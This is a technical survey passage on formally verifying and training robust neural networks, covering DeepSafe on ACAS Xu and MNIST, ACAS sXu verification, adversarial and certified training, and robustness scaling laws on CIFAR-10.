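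DeepSafe then turns each cluster into a ball around its mean, or centroid. It sets the radius r to the average distance from the centroid instead of the largest, because the outskirts of a cluster may contain few data points. For {0, 1, 2}, the average is 0.67, so the ball runs from 0.33 to 1.67 and excludes two of the three points that defined the region.

DeepSafe checks the densest clusters first, because a shared label is more believable where many known inputs lie close together. It defines the density of a cluster with n points and radius r as n/r, a crude measure because it ignores the number of dimensions. In five dimensions, doubling both n and r leaves this density unchanged, but the ball's volume grows 32-fold, so the number of points per unit volume falls by a factor of 16.

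### One query per wrong label

For each wrong label j, DeepSafe uses the verifier Reluplex to check whether any input within ℓ1 distance r of the centroid gives j a score at least as high as that of the cluster's own label. If Reluplex proves that no such input exists, the region is safe with respect to j. If this holds for every wrong label, the region is safe overall.

Gopinath and colleagues use the term "targeted robustness" for the guarantee that no input in the region gets one particular wrong label. In their example, the developers of a self-driving car may insist that its network never labels a green light red or a red light green, but accept that it sometimes labels a green light yellow. A proof for one label can therefore be useful even in a region that isn't completely safe.

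The query is a little stricter than the definition of targeted robustness. Suppose the logits for a green light are 2 for green, 3 for red and 5 for yellow. Red scores higher than green, so this is a counterexample to the query about red, although the network's label is yellow. A proof therefore establishes targeted robustness, but a counterexample shows only that the network can return a label other than the correct one, or that the correct label can tie with the target.

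Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves that none exists. DeepSafe therefore starts with the wrong label that scores highest at the centroid, since the network is most likely to assign that label by mistake. The queries for different labels don't depend on each other, so they can also run in parallel.

### Results for a collision-avoidance system

The first test was on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 neural networks. Each receives five numbers: the distance and direction of another aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

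For one of these networks, Gopinath's team clustered 2,662,704 labelled inputs. This produced 7,100 clusters with more than one input, averaging 375 inputs each, and 146 clusters with only one. The team ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster.

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Safe for every wrong label | 18 |
| Safe for some wrong labels, timeout on the others | 9 |
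| Timeout on every wrong label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |
| Not accounted for in the preprint | 4 |

The reported results add up to 36. The abstract of the 2018 conference version of *DeepSafe* by Gopinath, Katz and colleagues mentions "many" safe regions but gives no number, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy. By the preprint's figures, DeepSafe fully verified 40 clusters, which were 45% of those it tried and 0.6% of those with more than one input.

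An unexpected label isn't necessarily wrong, so the six clusters with counterexamples needed further checks. The network's developers suggested that a valid counterexample should have the same relative heading and speeds as nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. Reluplex therefore searched two slices of each cluster, fixing these three values and varying only the other aircraft's distance and direction.

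One slice used the centroid's heading and speeds, and the other used the combination that occurred most often in the cluster. If the second slice lies at distance s from the centroid, the search radius must be reduced to √(r² − s²) to stay inside the ball of radius r. For example, if r = 1 and s = 0.6, the search radius is 0.8.

For two of the six clusters, neither slice contained a counterexample. The other four had counterexamples that the experts accepted as valid but considered unimportant border cases. In two of the published examples, the network advised a strong left turn instead of a strong right one. Such errors may well occur where either turn would keep the aircraft apart.

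The filter is debatable because real aircraft aren't limited to the speeds and headings in a dataset, so the excluded counterexamples could still occur in flight. Excluding them is a judgement about which errors matter. A proof for one slice also doesn't show that the whole cluster is safe.

### How much of each cluster the proof covers

Gopinath and colleagues clustered the ACAS Xu data by ℓ2 distance, but Reluplex can only handle ℓ1 balls, which have flat sides. They therefore verified the ℓ1 ball with the same radius r as the ℓ2 ball. They justified this with the inequality ‖v‖₁ ≤ ‖v‖₂, which is reversed. For v = (0.3, 0.3), the ℓ1 length is 0.6 and the ℓ2 length is about 0.42.

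Their conclusion is still right. Since ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁, any point within ℓ1 distance r is also within ℓ2 distance r, so the ℓ1 ball lies inside the cluster's ball and so does any counterexample found there. They also acknowledged that a proof covers only the part they checked. That part is small. In five dimensions, the two volumes are

(2r)⁵/5! ≈ 0.27r⁵ for ℓ1, and 8π²r⁵/15 ≈ 5.26r⁵ for ℓ2,

so each of the 18 proofs covers only about 5% of its ball.

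Most of the data in a cluster probably lies outside this part too. In five dimensions, the ℓ1 length of a randomly oriented vector averages nearly 1.9 times its ℓ2 length, so a typical input would have to be within about half the average distance from the centroid to fall inside the verified region.

The preprint also seems to misstate the network's size. It describes eight hidden layers with 300 ReLUs each, or 2,400 in all. Kaulen and colleagues' report on the verification competition gives a total of 300 for each ACAS Xu network, and slides from Stony Brook University list 300 neurons in six layers. The smaller figure is more plausible, and it makes the verifier's proofs less impressive.

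Current verifiers could probably check these clusters much faster. If each of DeepSafe's queries took at most 116 seconds, the limit for ACAS Xu problems in the 2025 competition, four queries for each of the 7,100 clusters would take at most 38 days on one machine, compared with almost ten years at 12 hours per cluster. This estimate is rough because the competition's problems have different input regions. Verifiers based on linear bounds can also handle ℓ2 balls directly, so they could check each cluster's entire ball.

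### Results for handwritten digits

The second test used a digit classifier and the 60,000 MNIST training images. Gopinath's team used ℓ1 distance for both clustering and verification this time, so the problem with the norms didn't arise. They got 4,524 clusters with more than one image, averaging about 13 images each, and 3,029 single-image clusters. They then checked the ten densest clusters, again with a limit of 12 hours each.

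None of the ten clusters was safe. In eight, Reluplex found a counterexample for each of the nine wrong labels. In the other two, the densest, it found a counterexample for every wrong label except the lowest-scoring one at the centroid. Gopinath and colleagues don't say whether the remaining two of the 90 queries ended in a proof or a timeout.

A faster verifier wouldn't change this result, because no sound verifier can prove a property that has a counterexample. At most, a modern tool might settle the two remaining queries. Making the regions safe would require a different network or smaller regions.

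A network trained for ℓ∞ robustness might not be enough. An ℓ1 ball lets an attacker concentrate the whole change on a few pixels, so a proof for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 guarantees robustness only within an ℓ1 radius of 0.3. DeepSafe's regions are probably far larger. If the images in a cluster differ from their centroid by an average of 0.05 per pixel, r is 784 × 0.05 ≈ 39. An attacker could then turn about 39 black pixels white, which is enough to draw an extra stroke.

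DeepSafe's central hypothesis is that every input in the ball has the same true label. This can fail, because adding a stroke can turn a 1 into a 7, and a network that labels the result 7 would be right. Gopinath's team looked at the counterexamples as images to check that they were valid. Their published examples show a 1 that the network labels 8, 4 or 3. People can check 88 images this way, but checking thousands of clusters would be much harder.

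The hypothesis can also be false even when verification finds no counterexample. Verification shows that the network agrees with the cluster's label throughout a region, but both may be wrong if the data don't include the exceptions, as Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge. A ball can also extend into a neighboring cluster. k-means draws the border halfway between the two centroids, so this happens if r is more than half the distance between them. Shrinking the radius makes this less likely, and a developer can easily check whether any known input with another label lies inside the ball.

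Smaller regions avoid some of these problems. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe a version of DeepSafe that searches for a radius it can verify around each centroid, instead of testing a radius chosen beforehand. Their example is a network that predicts whether a driver's reaction will be slow, moderate or fast when a partly automated car hands back control. They suggest checking whether each input falls inside a verified region while the system runs, so that a safety controller could treat predictions for those inputs as more reliable.

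Such a guard would probably not help much with images. The centroid of a dozen handwritten digits is a blurred average, and the digits lie about r away from it on average. The MNIST counterexamples lie within that distance, so any verified radius must be smaller than r, and probably much smaller. Few real digits would then fall inside the region. A network with only five inputs and hundreds of data points per cluster suits this approach far better.

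### Boxes with a known correct label

Irfan, Julian and colleagues addressed several of DeepSafe's weaknesses in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They studied a prototype of ACAS sXu, a related system for small drones. Its original version looks up the best advice in a table covering a grid of 121 million situations, and uses the nearest grid point's advice for situations in between.

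The networks imitate this table with much less memory, so the table provides a correct answer for every input. Irfan's team grouped neighbouring grid points with the same label, then divided each group into boxes that contained no grid point with another label. The table gives every input in a box that box's label, because the input's nearest grid point is also in the box. DeepSafe had to assume that a region has one true label, whereas this construction guarantees it if the table is taken as the standard.

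Boxes are also easier to verify than ℓ2 balls, and because there are gaps between them, they exclude the borders where the label should change. They also exclude some other areas, which Irfan and colleagues left for later work.

If a box contained a counterexample, the team split it into four and checked the parts separately. They kept splitting until each side was 5% of the corresponding input's full range. The box's robust volume ratio is the share of its volume that they could prove robust. A large box with an error in one corner can therefore score 99%, whereas DeepSafe would have labeled it unsafe.

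Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, checked a random sample of 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total, from 45 networks. Most boxes took seconds, though three needed 96 processor threads. The median share of robust boxes per network was 99.66%, and 41 of the 45 networks were above 95%, but the worst was at 67.03%. These results give a much better picture of typical behaviour than DeepSafe's 40 densest clusters, because the sample was random and no box was left undecided.

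The team then asked whether the remaining errors could cause a collision. They divided the possible encounters into 34.6 million small cells, used a verifier to find every piece of advice the networks could give in each cell, and worked out where the aircraft could be one second later. They repeated this until the aircraft reached the same altitude, which covered every possible sequence of advice.

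The analysis proved that the aircraft would stay at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally, twice the required distance, even though the networks weren't robust everywhere. It assumed two fixed speeds, that the intruder never turns, and that the drone turns at exactly the advised rate. If both turn rates could be off by 0.2 degrees per second, the guaranteed separation fell to 475 feet, just below the requirement. The original table guaranteed less separation in both cases, 781 and 279.5 feet.

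This kind of analysis could prove that DeepSafe's border cases were unimportant, rather than leaving that to the experts' opinion. But it relies on equations for how aircraft move, and most image classifiers don't have a comparable model of what happens after a mistake.

### Regions taken from the network itself

DeepSafe became part of SafeDNN, a NASA project on making neural networks safe and understandable. Later work in the project also looked for regions with one label, but derived them from the network instead of from labelled data. Pasareanu's *SafeDNN* describes this as property inference. It produces rules of the form "if these units are on and those are off, the network returns this label", which a verifier such as Reluplex can then try to prove.

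If the conditions fix every unit up to some layer, the inputs that satisfy them form a single convex region. Other rules use only the units of one intermediate layer. These can group images that have quite different pixels but share a feature, such as digits that tilt to the right.

According to one rule for ACAS Xu, the network advises "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is 48,608 feet away, with its direction at −3.14 radians and relative heading at −2.83, whatever the two speeds. A pilot or engineer can read such a rule and needs to judge whether it makes sense, because it describes only what the network does, which may be wrong.

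The rules can also make other proofs easier. To prove that condition A leads to output B, one can find a pattern σ in an intermediate layer and then prove separately that A leads to σ and that σ leads to B. Pasareanu reports that this method settled an ACAS Xu property on which the direct proof had timed out.

Another SafeDNN method measures how much of the input space leads to a wrong label. It found the ACAS Xu network highly robust for "clear of conflict" but more vulnerable for weak left, strong left and strong right turns. Random testing gave similar results overall but missed some errors that occur in only a small part of the space.

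### Recent attempts at wider guarantees

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) also derives its regions from data. It studies a network that recognises anomalies in time series represented as histograms. The method takes the smallest and largest values at each point of the training histograms, adds limits on weighted sums and sometimes on local averages, and then tries to prove that every histogram within those limits gets the same label. This worked for only one type of anomaly. The limits fit the data more closely than a ball around an average, but someone has to choose them.

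*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) has the same motivation as DeepSafe, that designers care about all the relevant inputs rather than just one ball, but it verifies many small balls together to save time. The result still covers only the areas around the chosen images.

Other researchers have returned to the global rule but apply it only to inputs that the network classifies with, say, at least 90% confidence. Those inputs must keep their labels under small changes. This allows for legitimate class boundaries, provided that the network's confidence is below that level near them.

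The rule is much harder to verify than local robustness because both the original input and the changed one can vary, so the verifier has to analyze two runs of the network at once. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that earlier verifiers for this property could handle at most tens of neurons, compared with thousands for local robustness. It proposes a faster method based on zonotopes, a family of shapes that includes boxes and parallelograms. Even a hundredfold increase in network size would only reach the size of a small image classifier.

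A confidence threshold can also let a network pass without being any more robust. For example, dividing all of a network's logits by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged but lowers the confidence of every prediction, so no input would reach 90%. A claim of this kind should therefore include the share of real inputs that reach the threshold.

Another approach is to use a globally robust network, which comes with a function that checks each new input as it arrives, so there is no need to search for regions in advance. The function typically uses an upper limit K on how fast the margin between two logits can change, so a margin of f guarantees robustness within a radius of f/K. If K is too low, the guarantee is invalid.

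Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that attackers could exploit errors in earlier implementations. They also pointed out that many of these implementations use power iteration, which estimates how much a layer can stretch its input by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer's weights. Stopping too early can make the estimate too low. For a layer that stretches one direction by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, the starting vector (0.1, 1) gives an estimate of 1.04 after one step. A margin of 3 would then appear to guarantee a radius of 2.9, when the true figure is 1. Tobler's team wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that its certificates are sound.

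## Training networks to be robust, and the levels reached

Attacks and proofs measure the robustness a network already has, and ordinary training produces almost none. The 2020 RobustBench leaderboard includes a standard CIFAR-10 network that labels 94.78% of unmodified images correctly and 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255. To do better, developers have to change the training, using adversarial training to make a network resist attacks or certified training to make its robustness easier to prove.

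### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on labelled images small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry's team gave it in 2017, uses the loss at the worst allowed change:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), c) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and c is the correct label. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, repeating these steps:

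1. Draw a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled images.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Run ten steps of PGD against the current weights, with a step size of 2/255.
4. Compute the loss, using the attacked images.
5. Adjust the weights in the direction that lowers this loss.
6. Discard the attacked images, since the next batch needs an attack on the new weights.

The attack takes most of the computing time. If one forward pass through the network is one unit, an ordinary training step takes about 3 units and this adversarial training step takes 27, including 20 for the attack's ten PGD steps.

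PGD may stop at a local maximum, so the loss in step 4 is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training against a weak attack can reduce that lower bound while the worst-case loss stays high.

### Why clean accuracy falls

A small example shows why robustness can reduce accuracy. Suppose each of 3,072 pixel values is on average 0.01 above a midpoint in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 0.1. A single value barely helps to tell the classes apart, but the sum lies on average 5.5 standard deviations from its midpoint, so a classifier that adds up the values is almost never wrong. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, about 0.031, can shift every value by three times its useful signal and reverse almost every prediction.

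If we now add one value that differs from its midpoint by 0.1, a classifier that uses only this value is right 84% of the time without an attack and 75% under attack. Adversarial training favours this second classifier, although its clean accuracy is 16 points lower. Tsipras and colleagues made a similar argument in 2018.

On CIFAR-10, the network by Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy nearly 8 points below that of the standard network. Bartoldson's best network later reached a clean accuracy of 93.68%, about a point below the same standard network, although the best ordinary classifiers now get close to 100%.

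### TRADES

TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019, lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to trade for robustness. Its loss has two terms:

−log p_c(x) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)).

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unmodified image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pₖ(x) log(pₖ(x)/pₖ(x + δ)), which is zero if the attack leaves all the class probabilities unchanged. A larger β puts more weight on stable predictions.

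For example, suppose a developer compares two networks on one image in a two-class problem. Both give the correct class a probability of 0.6 under attack, but they differ in their confidence on the unmodified image.

| Correct class, clean | Under attack | Cross-entropy | KL | Loss, β = 1 | Loss, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.332 | 1.237 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.378 | 0.465 |

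With β = 1, training prefers the confident network. With β = 5, the value that Bartoldson's team used, it prefers the cautious one.

The original TRADES network has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 2 points lower than that of the network by Mądry's team, which has the same WideResNet-34-10 design, but its robust accuracy is 9 points higher. The new loss may not account for all of this gain, because plain adversarial training can do equally well if it stops at the right time.

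### How training goes wrong

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on new images drops late in training while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rice and colleagues found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that stopping training early matched most of the gains reported for newer training methods. Their WideResNet-34-20, trained with ordinary adversarial training, has 85.34% clean accuracy and 53.42% under AutoAttack. Both figures are slightly better than those of TRADES. Its robust accuracy is also 9 points higher than that of the network by Mądry's team, but its layers are twice as wide, which may explain part of the difference.

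In practice, developers keep the version of the network with the highest robust accuracy on validation images. Choosing it using the test images would make the final score too high.

Catastrophic overfitting is much more sudden and affects training that uses a single FGSM step instead of PGD to save time. By the accounting above, one attack step takes 2 units, so plain adversarial training takes about 5 units per training step with FGSM and 23 with ten steps of PGD. But with FGSM training, accuracy under PGD can collapse to nearly zero within one pass over the training data, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) reports this collapse in the ninth pass when training at 16/255.

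The network has learned to defeat FGSM without becoming robust. Suppose that t is the fraction of the budget used in the direction of the FGSM step, and that the wrong class leads the correct one by

−0.2 + 1.6t(1 − t).

The lead is increasing at t = 0, so FGSM takes the full step to t = 1. The lead there is −0.2 again, so the label is still correct. At t = 0.5 the lead is +0.2, so an adversarial example lies halfway along the path, but training never includes it.

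Lin traced the onset of the collapse to "abnormal" training examples, on which the attack step lowers the loss. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, which produces more such examples, and this cycle continues until the collapse. Lin's remedies include a penalty that suppresses these examples and small changes to the weights during training that disrupt the network's shortcuts.

Single-step training can still work at smaller budgets. Wong and colleagues (2020) used it with a random start and a small ResNet-18, and reached 43.21% under AutoAttack at 8/255, less than a point below the much larger network from Mądry's team. The method needs PGD checks on validation images throughout training, because FGSM results won't reveal a collapse in robustness.

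### More data, and better synthetic data

| CIFAR-10 network | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

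The two networks by Gowal and colleagues have the same design, so comparing them shows the effect of more data most clearly. Training on extra photographs raised robust accuracy by nearly 9 points and clean accuracy by nearly 6. With ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, robust accuracy rose from 74.50% to 80.53%.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and large collections of similar photographs are hard to find, so developers have turned to generated images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used up to 50 million images from a diffusion model and reached 70.69% robust accuracy. Bartoldson's team trained a network entirely on synthetic images, using each one only once, and reached 71.7%. Repeating images less often gives the network less opportunity to memorise them, which probably reduces robust overfitting.

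The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is zero if those statistics match.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and larger networks could raise robust accuracy. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, for a total of more than 230 runs. One of the formulas they fitted predicts the test loss from the number of weights N, the number of training images D and the FID:

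L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

with B = 9.89/(1 + FID)^0.28 and E = 0.48(1 + FID)^0.16.

L is the TRADES loss with β = 5. A separate fit converts it into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L.

The prediction can be checked against their best network, which has 366 million weights and which they trained on 500 million images, some of them repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which add up to a loss of 0.695 and a predicted accuracy of 73.7%. The measured accuracy under AutoAttack is 73.71%, but the match looks slightly better than it is because the attacks differ by one point and the training data included real images.

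The formula also shows why further progress now takes so much more compute. Doubling both N and D quadruples the compute and adds only about 1.5 points. Perfect synthetic images, with an FID of zero, would add about 4 points at the same size. Most of the predicted loss comes from E, which neither a larger network nor more images can reduce. With unlimited N and D, accuracy would level off at about 84% for an FID of 1.65 and about 90% for an FID of zero.

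These limits are extrapolated from training runs that used at most a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The team estimates that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Another of their formulas gives E = 0.52 at an FID of zero, which lowers the limit from 90% to 87%.

The practical advice is better supported, because Bartoldson's team tested it. As the compute budget grows, network size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, and earlier leading networks were too large for the amount of data used. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more data, reached 71.59%, about a point higher than the 267-million-weight network by Wang, Pang and colleagues on the same compute budget.

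In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) also fitted scaling laws to ask how long more compute could keep raising robustness. They note that many of the best networks are very large and come from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues describe this as a smaller study that did not account for the quality of synthetic images.

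Some gains may come from the design of the network instead. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation function bends, as measured by its maximum second derivative. With three training methods, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 peaked when this value was between 4 and 10. The value is 0.5 for the SiLU activation function in Bartoldson's networks, so a sharper function might help there too. The evidence is preliminary because Yu's team trained each setting only once and used much smaller networks.

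### When the attack changes what the picture shows

The usual budgets rest on the assumption that no perturbation within them changes an image's true label. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. Three members of the group labelled each altered image and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also labelled the images.

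People's average accuracy on the full test set is 90.46%, assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly. This means they labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly. Their accuracy was about 25% higher on the original versions of the same images, so the attack caused much of the difficulty. GPT-4 labelled only 44.12% of the altered images correctly.

The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most people chose the same wrong class as the network, and the images clearly seem to show that class. For instance, one image labelled "horse" no longer looks like a horse. The rest of the invalid images don't clearly show anything.

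To get a perfect score on this benchmark, a network would therefore have to return some labels that no longer fit the pictures. Without the invalid images, the best network classifies 7,371 of 9,273 images correctly (79.49%), and the estimated accuracy for people rises to 96.46%.

The human study had only three participants, who worked in the same group as the researchers. Its limit of about 90% closely matches the scaling law's, but this is weak confirmation. The human figure depends on which network the attack targeted. Gaziv and colleagues had earlier found that people are more easily fooled by images made to attack a robust network, so the share of invalid images may well grow as networks improve.

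### The highest scores so far

RobustBench lists Bartoldson's 73.71% as the best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255. MeanSparse (Amini and colleagues, 2024) is second. It takes the same network after training and adds an operation that removes small variations in the network's internal values. The modified network has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Auto-PGD with BPDA lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's score. The apparent gain probably came from gradient masking.

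Wang claims higher robust accuracy from replacing a network's final layer with one whose outputs can change discontinuously. With this layer, Bartoldson's network reached 76.4% accuracy under Wang's combination of attacks, while its clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The unmodified network scored 74.1% in the same test, slightly above its leaderboard figure, so Wang's attacks are probably a little weaker than the standard version of AutoAttack.

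The 76.4% is also hard to interpret because the new layer compares an image with an average for each class, and these averages depend partly on the other images in the same batch. The same image can therefore get different labels in different batches. RobustBench requires a fixed output for each image, and a fair test would also have to specify whether the attacker can choose the rest of the batch. The result is better treated as unconfirmed until someone else attacks the network.

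Wang also tested leading ImageNet networks on 5,000 images with perturbations of up to 4/255. A network by Xu and colleagues had 58.3% robust accuracy and MeanSparse had 58.5%, about twice the figure for the 2019 network by Engstrom and colleagues. With the new layer, the two networks reached 60.6% and 60.5%, respectively, but the same doubts apply to these gains.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

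The 73.71% robust accuracy of Bartoldson's network is unproven, and verifiers can't yet handle a network of that size at this perturbation budget. Certified training aims for a lower robust accuracy that can be proved, by replacing the attack in each training step with a bound on the worst case.

The simplest version, by Gowal and colleagues (2018), uses interval bounds. For each wrong class j, these give a number m_j that the correct class's lead over j can't fall below within the budget. Cross-entropy depends only on these leads, so the worst-case loss is at most

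log(1 + Σ e^(−m_j)), summed over the wrong classes.

Training adjusts the weights to lower this value, usually starting with a tiny ε and increasing it gradually. Adversarial training lowers a loss that may be smaller than the true worst case, whereas certified training lowers one that may be larger.

The two-input network from the section on verification shows the difference. Its true minimum margin is 0.4, so an ideal attack would find a loss of log(1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.51. Interval bounds put the margin at −0.6, which gives a loss of 1.04. Training on this second loss would keep changing the network, although it is already robust, until interval bounds could prove its robustness.

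Training with tighter bounds often gives worse networks, which is surprising because tighter bounds should reduce the pressure that lowers accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues (2021) explained that training needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, which some tighter bounds don't provide.

A common rule for linear bounds uses a lower line of slope 1 for a unit whose input range extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise. In the same small network, for example, the first unit's input range is −2 to 2, exactly on the dividing line, so a tiny change in one weight can switch the slope and move the bound on the margin from −0.6 to −1.6. Gradients do not reflect this jump. Interval bounds change continuously, and training can change the network until they become tight enough.

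### Mixing attacks with bounds

Recent methods reduce the cost to accuracy by using bounds over only part of the budget, or by giving them less weight.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues (2022), first runs an attack and then computes interval bounds for a small box around the image the attack finds. The box stays inside the allowed set but covers only a fraction of it. In the two-input example, suppose the attack stops at the centre and the small box has a tenth of the full width. The second unit is then always off, and the interval bound is exactly 0.4. The resulting loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case over the full budget, which is acceptable during training because a verifier checks the full budget afterwards.

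MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues (2023), takes a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × loss from interval bounds.

With α = 0.1, the example has a loss of 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 1.04 ≈ 0.57. Developers can raise α to make proofs easier or lower it to keep more accuracy. For CIFAR-10, De Palma's team reported about 80% clean and 63% certified accuracy at 2/255, and about 53% and 35% at 8/255. SABR's results were within about a point of these.

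Small differences between such methods may not be reliable. In *CTBench* (2024), Mao, Balauca and Vechev re-ran the main methods, using the same training schedule and verifier for each and carefully tuning the settings. Almost all did better than originally reported, and the advantage of the newer methods shrank considerably.

### Networks with a built-in limit

Another approach limits how fast the outputs can change as the input changes, so that one run of the network is enough to compute a certificate. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Kr. The constants of successive layers multiply, so if every layer has a constant of 1 in ℓ2, the whole network does too. The constants need careful control, since ten layers with a constant of 1.1 could stretch a change by a factor of 2.6.

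Suppose the list of logits as a whole can move no further than the image does. The difference between two logits then changes by at most √2 times that distance, so the certified radius is

(highest logit − second-highest logit) / √2.

Suppose the top two logits are 3.0 and 2.0, and the difference between any two logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2. Then the label can't change within an ℓ2 distance of 1.0/√2, or about 0.71. Dividing by a larger constant would give a valid but smaller radius. It is hard to keep the constant low while leaving the network flexible enough to classify well.

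For ℓ∞ perturbations, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced the usual weighted sums with units that compute the ℓ∞ distance between their input x and a stored vector w, plus a constant. If no value in x changes by more than ε, the unit's output can't change by more than ε. This holds for every layer, so each logit changes by at most ε and the margin between two logits by at most 2ε. Half the margin between the top two logits is therefore a certified radius. A version with improved training reached about 40% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than MTL-IBP at the same radius.

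Le and Cao list more recent gains. Altstidl and colleagues (2024) improved certified accuracy by up to 3.95 points by training on generated images, so synthetic data can improve certified accuracy as well as accuracy under attack. LipNeXt, the 2026 design with up to two billion weights, gained up to 8 points.

### The gap between attacks and proofs

The following figures are for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes. The smoothing results come from the ℓ2 tables by Sun and colleagues, which apply here because an ℓ∞ box of 2/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.43, and a box of 8/255 fits inside one of radius 1.74. The smoothing results are the best figures at the next larger radii in those tables, 0.5 and 1.75.

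| Budget | Accuracy under attack, Bartoldson and colleagues | Certified, MTL-IBP | Certified, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | between 74% and 94% | about 63% | at least 57% |
| 8/255 | 74% | about 35% | at least 9% |

The first entry is a range because the leaderboard doesn't cover 2/255. Accuracy at 2/255 can't exceed clean accuracy, and it should be no lower than accuracy at 8/255, because the larger limit also allows every smaller change.

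At 8/255, the gap between Bartoldson's network and MTL-IBP is about 38 points. Part of it may come from images on which the MTL-IBP network is robust but the verifier found no proof, and part may come from the network being less robust than Bartoldson's. Attacking the MTL-IBP network would separate the two causes. The difference between its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy is the most that missing proofs can explain, and the rest of the gap is due to its lower robustness.

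The MTL-IBP network labels only about 53% of unmodified images correctly, so even a perfect verifier couldn't certify more than that. At least 20 of the 38 points are therefore accuracy given up. The true share is probably much larger, because networks trained to be provably robust tend to have certified accuracies within a few points of their accuracy under attack. The difference was only 0.64 points for the MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues (2020).

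Provability accounts for only part of the lost accuracy, since Bartoldson's network is also far larger and used 300 million extra images. The gap is about 22 points when measured against the best network without extra data in the 2020 table, which reached 57.14% under attack.

Adversarially trained networks keep their accuracy, but their bounds are so loose that a verifier may prove little or nothing about them. Better verifiers would help most with these networks, whereas certified training mainly needs methods that give up less accuracy.

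### How much depends on the random seed

Two training runs with the same settings but different random seeds can produce networks with quite different certified accuracies, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the images. In an extreme case, the certified accuracies of the ten MNIST networks that Le and Cao verified had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points.

They repeated the experiment with images of the Martian surface, which the networks classified as showing frost or not. They reduced the images to 28 × 28 greyscale pixels and stopped training at 84% accuracy. Across seeds, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six budgets and 11.8 points at the largest budget, 0.0009, compared with only 0.2 points for clean accuracy.

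The Mars results weaken Le and Cao's comparison with eleven published improvements in certified accuracy. The standard deviation exceeds all eleven improvements only at the largest budget. At each of the other five budgets, at least five of the improvements exceed it.

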